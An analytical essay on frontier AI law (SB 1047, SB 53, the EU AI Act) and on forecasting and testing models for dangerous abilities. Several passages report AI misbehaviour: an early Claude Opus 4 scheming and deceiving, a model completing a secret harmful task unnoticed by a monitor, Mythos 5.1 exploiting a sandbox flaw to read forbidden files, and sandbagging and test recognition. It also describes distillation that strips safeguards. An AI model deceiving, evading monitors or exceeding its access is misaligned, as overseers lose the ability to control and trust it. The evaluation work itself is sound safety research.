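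Size seems to limit what a student model can learn. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that distilled reasoning was worthwhile from about 7 billion weights upward. Smaller models tended to reason at length and reach wrong answers. But small models can still do well on a narrow task. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion weights learned from one with 671 billion and performed comparably to an ordinary model with 32 billion when both had relevant documents.

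*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a hazardous area of chemistry, fine-tuning an open model on a safeguarded frontier model's outputs closed about 40 percent of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. The effect grew with the frontier model's ability and the amount of data. A company can therefore keep its weights private, maintain its safeguards and still contribute to a dangerous model that someone else controls.

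Companies already distil each other's models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Training a model like DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion weights per token, on that many tokens would take about 7 × 10^21 operations, or roughly $10,000 of computing. New York's repealed distillation clause had a $5 million threshold, so it would not have covered such a run unless the cost of the student model's earlier training also counted.

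Distillation may pass on common skills better than rare ones. In its government evaluation, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 difficult tasks, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. That explanation would fit the mathematics results, but it is speculative.

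### The experiments and the legal thresholds

The table shows how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each modification falls below SB 1047's fine-tuning limit and the European fallback for models with systemic risk. The operation counts are estimates from the formulas and prices used earlier.

| Modification | Operations | Orders of magnitude below SB 1047's limit (3 × 10^25) | Orders of magnitude below the European fallback (3.3 × 10^24) |
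|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a hacking agent for eight chip-hours (Wei and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10^19 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuning a filtered model on 305 million tokens (O'Brien and colleagues) | 1.3 × 10^19 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| $50 of tampering | 3.6 × 10^19 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| The same 305 million tokens on a model with a trillion weights | 1.8 × 10^21 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Training on 16 million exchanges | 7 × 10^21 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
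| 1 percent of a 10^26 training run | 10^24 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Budget of $1 million to $10 million, as OpenAI assumed | 7 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^24 | 1.6 to 0.6 | From 0.7 below to 0.3 above |

The European one-third rule would put the limit for gpt-oss at about 10^24 operations, which would cost around $1.4 million. Most of OpenAI's assumed range would therefore exceed that limit.

Legislators can't fix this by lowering the limit. The $50,000 hospital fine-tune from the previous section takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, a thousand times as many as $50 of tampering. A limit low enough to cover the tampering would also cover the hospital and nearly everyone else who adapts a model. A higher limit helps to show who did most of the work, but changes below it can still be dangerous.

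These experiments do not show that every cheap change is dangerous. OpenAI's researchers had far more resources than a typical attacker and still could not make gpt-oss outperform o3 overall. The experiments also did not test very large modifications, since none came near 3 × 10^25 operations on a frontier model.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify changes by kind rather than by compute. Jailbreaking and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback would count as substantial, while minor fine-tuning, new instructions and access to documents would count as insubstantial. The proposal would deal with removed refusals much better than a compute limit does. But new instructions gave the hacking agent its largest gain, and access to documents got around the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, so two of the most effective changes in these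 experiments would be classed as insubstantial. Another option is to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed, which is more accurate but requires somebody to test every version.

For cheap changes, it is more practical to make the original developer test the model with its refusals removed, with tools, and after a serious attempt at fine-tuning. The developer also needs to leave a margin for techniques that nobody has invented yet, which Davidson and colleagues call a "safety buffer". The margin matters most for open-weight models because, as the UK government's AI Security Institute points out, the developer can't improve their safeguards after release.

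## Assessing danger before training begins

Once a model exists, a developer can test how dangerous it could become by removing its refusals, giving it tools and fine-tuning it. Wiener's first version of SB 1047 also required developers to judge a model's danger before training it. At that stage, a developer has only a design, some data and reserved chips, so it can only estimate how well the model will perform and compare it with models that have already been tested. Legislators dropped this requirement in June 2024, and the final bill instead required a written plan for later tests.

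### The positive safety determination

Under the California Legislature's February 2024 text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a reasonable safety margin and later modifications.

The bill's allowance for modifications was broad, counting a capability even if it appeared only after outside experts had altered the model to demonstrate it. The bill didn't specify the size of the safety margin, but a developer could have based it on the finding by Davidson and colleagues that cheap improvements often have the same effect as five times the training compute. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would then have had to consider whether a model trained with 10^27 operations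 could be dangerous.

A developer could take a shortcut to the determination if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had one, or than a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. So once the leading company had tested a model and found it harmless, a rival planning a weaker one could rely on that result. *Thoughts on SB 1047* predicted that only about three organisations at a time would be unable to use the shortcut, because their next models might be better than any already cleared.

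The shortcut's weakness was that the relevant benchmarks measured general performance. A model trained on an unusual amount of virology might score below a cleared model in mathematics and programming but contain far more knowledge about viruses. But its developer couldn't safely have relied on the comparison alone, because a determination that ignored foreseeable risks was unreasonable and didn't protect the developer.

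A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The developer was then exempt from most of the bill's duties.

A developer that couldn't make the determination could usually still train the model. It first had to protect the weights against theft, be able to shut the model down, follow government and industry guidance, and write a safety and security protocol. It also could not start training if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. After training, it had to test the model and decide again whether it could make the determination. If it still couldn't, it had to put safeguards in place before release, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

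The duty to refrain was the closest the bill came to banning a training run. Most developers could probably have met it with good security, since outsiders can't easily misuse a model they can't access. It would have been a real obstacle for a company that couldn't protect its weights or had reason to think the model might escape.

### Honest mistakes and perjury

By 20 March, Wiener had added a rule for honest mistakes. In the California Legislature's April text, a developer that made a "good faith error" still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had taken the precautions it had skipped. The rule works for a mistake that the first tests reveal, but not for an ability that users discover six months after release.

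A developer that missed the deadline could have broken the law only if its determination was unreasonable. But the bill counted as foreseeable any risk that a developer of a comparable model had identified by the time of release, and it didn't require that developer to have published its finding. A determination that was reasonable before training could therefore have become unreasonable months later because of something only a competitor knew.

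The perjury clause attracted more attention. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* warns that developers could face up to four years in prison. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) answers that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, and quotes Wiener as saying that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury". An engineer who wrongly expected a model to be harmless would not have committed perjury, but an executive who had seen a forecast of danger and certified the opposite would have. Legislators replaced the perjury penalty with ordinary civil liability in August. Brookings thinks the change may have made little difference, since prosecutors rarely win perjury cases.

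### Why legislators dropped the determination

Industry groups led by CalChamber argued that the bill made training impossible. They said a developer needed to test the model to make the determination, but had to make the determination before training it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in April that the developer only had to decide *whether* it could make the determination. The committee expected most developers to be unable to make it before training, and to train with safeguards instead.

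The groups had a point about the science, since a company at the frontier could hardly ever have made the determination in advance. But the committee was right about the text, because a company that failed to make the determination could still train its model.

Two weeks later, Wiener renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall determine" to "may determine", so a developer could now adopt the safeguards without making the determination. A later draft from the California Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude" with "provide reasonable assurance", one of several changes to the bill's standard of care.

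In June, the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption. In its analysis, the committee called it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists" and quoted CalChamber's objection at length, although the exemption was by then optional. The committee also argued that it made little sense to exempt some models completely when the bill treated all models above a certain size as inherently risky. That argument is hard to reconcile with another passage in the analysis, where the committee accepts that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, because the exemption was meant for such models.

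The amendments also removed the duty to refrain from training, and the committee did not explain why. Although the industry had called the exemption unworkable, removing it meant more work for companies behind the frontier, which would have needed a full protocol and assessment for every covered model.

| Version of SB 1047 | Judgement about danger before training | Explicit duty not to start training | When the developer had to assess the trained model |
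|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Required: could it make a positive safety determination? | Yes, if unreasonable risk remained | After training, unless it had made the determination |
| April 2024 | Optional: it could claim a limited duty exemption | Yes, if unreasonable risk remained and it had no exemption | After training, unless exempt |
| June 2024 | None | No | Before use or release |
| August 2024 (passed) | None | No | Before release, or use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance |

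### The protocol in the final bill

The final text from the California Legislature required a developer to have its safety and security protocol in place before training began. The protocol had to describe:

- the protections and procedures that would keep the risk of critical harm from being unreasonable
- a testing procedure for the model and its derivatives, including how the tests would allow for later modifications
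- how the tests would deal with the possibility that someone might use the model to create another dangerous one
- the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down
- how the developer could change the protocol itself

The requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and review the protocol every year.

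Before releasing the model or putting it to ordinary use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The bill did not require developers to test a model before training it, which would have been impossible.

Many people believed otherwise, and news reports added to the confusion. Tech.co's *California Lawmakers Pass Controversial AI Bill* lists a "strict testing procedure" among the precautions companies had to take "ahead of training". Companies did have to write the procedure before training, but a reader could easily think they had to carry it out then too. Chamber of Progress went further, claiming that companies had to certify a model's safety before they had begun testing it. The wording it quoted came from the exemption that the Assembly committee removed in June, which developers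 had never been required to claim.

Supporters usually separated the duties that applied before training from those that applied before deployment. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* lists security, shutdown and reporting of protocols before training, and safeguards before deployment. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* puts the assessment under the heading "Prior to deployment".

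The move to a protocol made sense, but the final bill dropped a useful requirement. The February version required the protocol to name "specific tests and test results" that would be enough to exclude a hazardous capability, so the developer would have set a pass mark before it knew the score. The final bill required only a testing procedure, so a company could have published a good plan, obtained a worrying result and then argued that the result was acceptable. A developer can set a pass mark without predicting what the model will be able to do, so the objection about models that don't yet exist doesn't apply to this requirement.

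### Predicting loss from smaller runs

Developers can predict an untrained model's loss, its average error in predicting text, quite well. To forecast it, a developer trains several small models with a similar design and data and measures how the loss falls as compute rises. The results usually fit a power law, which researchers call a scaling law:

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. The developer chooses E, a and b to fit the small runs.

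Suppose a company trains three small models and wants to predict the loss of a model trained with 10^26 operations. The numbers are invented.

| Training compute | Loss | Drop from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.200 (measured) | – |
| 10^22 | 2.100 (measured) | 0.100 |
| 10^23 | 2.020 (measured) | 0.080 |
| 10^24 | 1.956 (predicted) | 0.064 |
| 10^25 | 1.905 (predicted) | 0.051 |
| 10^26 | 1.864 (predicted) | 0.041 |

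Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a fixed fraction of the previous drop. Here the fraction is four-fifths, so the company can fill in the remaining rows. As compute increases, the loss would approach 1.70, which is E, and b is about 0.097. At $2 per chip-hour, the three small runs cost about $154,000 in total, compared with $139 million for the full run.

Small errors grow when a prediction extends this far. If the third model's loss had been 2.025 instead of 2.020, each drop would be three-quarters of the one before, and the prediction would rise to about 1.895. The difference of 0.03 is nearly as large as the reduction in loss the company could expect from another tenfold increase in compute. Developers therefore use many small runs. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth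 of the compute.

### Why a predicted loss doesn't settle the question

Researchers normally measure loss in natural logarithms, so a loss of 1.864 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 15.5 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for the largest of the three small models. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent.

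One problem is that loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million concerns dangerous virology, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, which is a large improvement. The overall loss falls by only 0.000002, which is far too little to notice.

Long tasks cause a different problem. If a task has 30 steps and one mistake ruins it, steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden jump in the final result:

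| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 30 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 98% | 55% |

A small model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time would complete the whole task about once in 800 attempts. Its developer would probably see no successes and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the "emergent" abilities other researchers had reported looked sudden only because of all-or-nothing scoring. If they are right, a developer could score each step of a task separately in small models and extrapolate to larger ones, but it would have to know what the steps are. Some steps in making a biological weapon involve practical laboratory skill, and it isn't clear which steps stop amateurs.

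The loss also describes the model at the end of its main training run, before reinforcement learning and tools, which can greatly increase its capabilities. In a statement quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Wiener said that average performance was predictable from compute, but performance on any individual task was less predictable. He argued that large models should therefore be tested, since nobody could rule out danger without testing.

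### Forecasting particular abilities

Developers have had some success predicting scores on ordinary benchmarks. For Llama 3.1, Meta predicted how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, then converted this into a test score using results from earlier models. On a set of school science questions, the forecast covered a roughly ten-thousandfold increase in compute and was only slightly too low.

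Performance on school science questions is relatively easy to predict, because there are plenty of questions and small models already get some right. In a 2025 review of published results, Lourie, Hu and Cho found that benchmark scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly unimportant changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

Forecasts for the whole field can be more accurate than forecasts for a single model. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best AI agents would solve 87 percent of a well-known set of programming problems by the start of 2026. The best published score at the end of 2025 was about 81 percent. The forecast was fairly close, but it is little help in predicting what any particular company's next model will do, and even less help with biology.

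Trends can also change speed. In March 2025, the evaluation group METR estimated that the length of software tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, it put the doubling time for models released since 2023 at a little over four months. Task length would grow roughly threefold in a year at the first rate and roughly sevenfold at the second. A developer that had based its safety margin on the slower trend would have needed to double that margin.

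These methods can't "reasonably exclude" a dangerous ability in a model that will be better than any model already tested. They are more useful for a model that will be clearly weaker than one already tested, if it has no unusual training data. The February bill's comparison was therefore the most feasible part of the determination. The committee could have kept it, added a requirement to check for specialised training, and required all other developers to write a protocol.

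### Tests during training

Before training ends, a developer can test checkpoints, which are copies of the weights it regularly saves so that it can resume after a hardware failure. In the example above, the company had to extrapolate from the largest of its small models across a thousandfold increase in compute, but from a checkpoint halfway through the full run, it would only have to extrapolate across a twofold increase.

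Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, shows how such tests can help. The outside group Apollo Research tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic also found that early versions followed harmful instructions too easily, partly because it had accidentally left out a set of training data, and corrected this before release. These were problems of behaviour more than ability, but testing only finished models would have found them later, when they were more expensive to fix.

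Tests of checkpoints can also be misleading. Midway through the main training run, a model can continue a text but often can't follow instructions reliably, so testers need to fine-tune a copy first. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of the run, which improves the model noticeably, so an earlier checkpoint may look weaker than it should. Reinforcement learning can add abilities quickly with relatively little compute, so a testing schedule based only on the number of operations could miss them.

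### What Europe and the American states require during development

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold. Companies book their chips long in advance, so they will normally know this before training ends.

A developer that disputes the presumption of systemic risk before training ends has to rely on forecasts and comparisons, much as it would have for a positive safety determination. The main difference is that the Commission can reject the argument, whereas under SB 1047 the developer would have decided for itself and sworn to its reasons.

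The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign it agree to run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's development, and a full risk assessment before release. They can define the trigger points by time, compute, stage of development or other criteria, and can automate the lighter tests. They must also finish their safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, which may be well before training ends. These duties resemble SB 1047's protocol, with tests during training added. But each developer chooses its own trigger points, so it could space them too widely.

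The American state laws apply mainly when a developer releases a model or uses it internally. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. It may need a framework as soon as it starts training, but the law doesn't require it to forecast risk before training or test the model at checkpoints. The New York and Illinois laws follow the same pattern.

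A model can do damage before release or extensive internal use, as in the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test environment. Even SB 1047 would not have required an assessment of a model that its developer was using only for training and reasonable evaluation, although its security and shutdown duties would already have applied. A compute threshold may trigger testing too late or too early for this kind of danger. It would be better to require a test before the developer first lets a model run code or use a network without close supervision, whatever stage of training it has reached.

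## Testing a trained model for dangerous abilities

Once a model is trained, its developer can test it on tasks instead of forecasting its performance. The laws give little guidance on which tasks to use. SB 53 requires a large developer to set its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and explain how it assesses them, but doesn't prescribe any tests. The developer has to turn a phrase like "expert-level" help with a biological weapon into tasks that a computer or a panel of experts can score.

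### From a phrase in a law to a test

A developer usually starts by deciding which attackers it is worried about. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

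The developer then works out the steps that lead from the idea to the harm. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic, for example, has to choose a pathogen, obtain it, produce enough of it and spread it. A model may be little help with steps where the main obstacle is money or access, so the developer looks for those where advice could make the difference. Google DeepMind sets its "Critical Capability Levels" in this way, by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it.

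If the developer decides that amateurs mostly fail at laboratory work, it could ask the model why an experiment went wrong, have it plan a long procedure, or watch beginners try the work with the model's help. It also needs to set a score it would consider worrying. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 out of 1 as notable on its long virology tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, Anthropic's threshold is the average human expert score of 0.221.

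The testers next try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse requests, and give it search tools and time to reason. They still need to allow a safety margin when the score is low, since somebody may later improve the model cheaply. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level to give early warning.

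Testing a model's safeguards is separate from testing its abilities. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a cybersecurity request, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters triggered consistently across all of Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, so the company concluded that the public version was no more useful to a hacker than Opus 4.8. It also hired people to attack the filters and found no break of "critical severity". This kind of evidence holds only while the filters work, and a developer that publishes its model's weights can't rely on it at all.

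### Benchmarks in biology

Current models do very well on computer-based biology tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on Anthropic's two long virology tasks and 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average. On a harder exercise, which required finding patterns in unfamiliar genetic sequences and designing new ones, it roughly matched the best of 57 human specialists. Anthropic treats the exercise as a "necessary but insufficient" early sign that a model can design new biological sequences.

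Small differences between models' scores on these tests mean little. When Anthropic updated the software for the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. The company plans to drop a test of whether models can get around the screening that DNA suppliers use. That test's automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus.

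*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also measured how much models help novices on such tests. Novices answered about 5 percent of the questions correctly with ordinary internet access and over 17 percent when they also had models, so their accuracy was between three and four times as high. The paper's headline result, that they were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of the share of right answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 0.051 without models and 0.277 with them, which was higher than the average expert's score in Anthropic's comparison.

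### Beginners in a laboratory

If such scores carried over to practical work, many amateurs could already do a virologist's job. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested whether they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

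Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

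The models often got practical details wrong, such as genetic sequences and materials, and beginners could rarely tell. People who used the models more did not do better. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

The models may have given some uplift that the trial failed to detect. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For the core tasks, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.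 A model that more than doubles an attacker's chance of success would meet the but-for test, and the results don't show whether these models had an effect that large.

The trial is still the best public evidence on hands-on work, and a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of uplift. But it used models from mid-2025, and both models and their users have improved since. The researchers warn against using the results as a worst case. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real amateur would have to find.

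### Developers' own trials

The human trials Anthropic has published this year mostly involve plans on paper. For Mythos 5.1, experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights that few specialists could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic says no expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

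In one exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using models. The graders could not reliably tell which teams had plant-disease specialists. This suggests the model made up for much of the missing expertise, though five teams are too few to prove it.

Anthropic repeated this kind of exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

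Participants' opinions are weak evidence of how much a model helps. In the Active Site trial, people without models became more convinced over time that models would have helped them, while people who had models became less convinced. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimated how much an earlier model sped up their work.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but complains that the company hasn't explained what test result would have changed its conclusion. SB 1047's first version would have made developers name such results in advance. Without that requirement, a developer can describe each new model as a modest improvement on the last and never conclude that one has reached the threshold.

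### Cyberattacks

Cyber tests can be more realistic because both the test and the real attack happen on computers. ExploitBench, one of the tests in Anthropic's system card, uses 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. It divides an attack into 16 achievements, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker wants. Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.8 of them in a single uninterrupted attempt. The testers also ran a version in which software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early, which is a simple form of elicitation.

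Government institutes test whether a model can put such skills together. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and control. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. The network had no human defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that it could do the same to a well-protected company. The institute and its American counterpart jointly evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model, for the same purpose.

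In February, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reported an "emerging industry consensus" on the main cyber thresholds (*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026)). The companies' latest decisions don't clearly reflect this consensus. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers, which is for models that still need human input to complete large operations. The upper tier is for models that can run whole operations alone and develop new methods of attack.

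Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model whose cyber abilities it rated "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That sounds much like Anthropic's upper tier. Astra may be better at hacking, or OpenAI may have a lower threshold, but we can't tell which from the published ratings. Google DeepMind uses a third scale, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber ability but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' policies.

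SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if no human meaningfully supervises it. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's upper tier cover such attacks, while Anthropic's lower tier covers help for human attackers.

### Acting without permission

SB 53 also covers a model that evades its developer's or user's control. Testers can't safely let a model try to escape, so they measure the skills it would need. Anthropic gives its models an ordinary computing task and a secret harmful one, while a second model monitors for suspicious behavior. Mythos 5.1 completed the secret task unnoticed in up to 22 percent of attempts. Mythos Preview had done so in 15 percent, but against an older and weaker monitor.

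Such a test shows what a model can do when told to be secretive. Incidents are better evidence of what it will do on its own. During an outside group's tests, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its isolated environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The incident may be more informative because nobody had designed it as a test of escape.

Developers also test whether models can automate AI research. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days before its release and concluded that the model was still below expert level in research judgement and probably could not reliably automate projects lasting several weeks. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a sustained doubling of its research speed because of AI, which the company said it had not seen.

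According to Mowshowitz, METR was estimating by November that AI had made research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. He thinks Mythos 5.2 should have crossed the threshold, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. Automated research is not on SB 53's list of harms, so the developer's decision here has no direct counterpart in the law.

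### What a failed test can show

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring it out. In the simplest case, the model refuses the task. Even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused biology tasks or did them badly, though Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions. Poor instructions, missing tools or too little time can also hide an ability. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a published failure unless the developer also explains how hard it tried to bring out the ability.

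Too few attempts can also hide an ability. If a model fails every one of *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is given by:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n for large n

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it fails all of 100 attempts, the rate could still be as high as 3 percent, which would be enough for an attacker who can retry a computer attack thousands of times undetected.

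More attempts don't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. It might do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave unusually well. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and reading that reasoning is one of the main ways to catch sandbagging. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. One limitation of Anthropic's case that misalignment risk is low, according to its *Risk Report* (August 2026), is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

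Passing a test is less ambiguous than failing one, since a model can't easily pass a good test by accident. But it may have seen the answers in training or exploited careless grading. The beginners in Active Site's laboratory also showed that a model's real ability may not help the people who most need it. Experts can notice a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so they may gain more from the same model than the amateurs the tests are often supposed to represent.

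### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Test results are often too uncertain to show whether a model is dangerous, so a developer has to decide whether it would rather risk treating a safe model as dangerous or a dangerous one as safe. Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Opus 4. In a trial before the release, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63 percent on average, about two and a half times the 25 percent average of those with only the internet.

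Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 provided the degree of uplift it called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), though it had not shown that the model did. It therefore released Opus 4 with the safeguards for that level, including filters against weapons questions and better protection of the weights.

Anthropic's reasoning is close to the "reasonably exclude" test in SB 1047's first version, but Anthropic applied it voluntarily and to a finished model, where it makes more sense than before training.

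The Active Site trial began a month later, and Opus 4 was among the models participants could use. Its main result looks reassuring, but it could not exclude a 2.6-fold increase, so it would not have let Anthropic rule out the danger either. Whether the trial is a reason to keep the safeguards or remove them depends on whether one demands proof of safety or proof of danger. Demanding proof of safety seems more sensible when the possible harm is an epidemic and the safeguards cause biologists some inconvenience.

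The precaution has since become routine. In September 2026, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-1 threshold, which is similar in scope to the old biology threshold. In the summary of the same document, it wrote more directly that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The company applied the safeguards, as it had with earlier models.

Anthropic has been less strict about CB-2. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Anthropic had needed to rule out CB-2, as it had with ASL-3 in 2025, Mythos 5 might well have failed. Instead, it weighed the evidence, and it restricted access to advanced biology despite its finding. In an outside review of the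 same finding for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out how much the finding depends on exercises with human experts, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

Precautionary safeguards also affect harmless users. The filters on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, caught many everyday health questions and passed them to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced these transfers by about 85 percent in the company's tests. A developer can therefore make a precaution less disruptive to harmless users after release without first determining how dangerous the model is.

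OpenAI reasoned the same way about Astra's hacking skills. Before the release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level. By the release on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and it strengthened the model's safeguards. It also said it would initially offer the most advanced cyber work only to a group of testers (OpenAI). Acting before it was certain gave the company time to prepare.

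### Records, summaries and government reviews

SB 1047 would have required developers to record their tests and results, where reasonably possible, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was available plus five years. The requirement would have been easier to meet with ExploitBench, which software grades automatically, than with a panel of experts, because a new panel might give quite different ratings, as the three chemists did.

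The bill required developers to keep these records but did not require them to publish them, which avoided a conflict between disclosure and secrecy. A test works best if its questions stay secret, because otherwise the next model may learn the answers in training. The sequences in Anthropic's exercise with 57 human specialists are unpublished for this reason. Some biology results would also help an attacker.

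SB 53 requires less detail but more public disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published. Anthropic names the framework it uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU code of practice, and reports test results in a system card of more than 200 pages. Another company could publish a few paragraphs and argue that they also meet the summary requirement.

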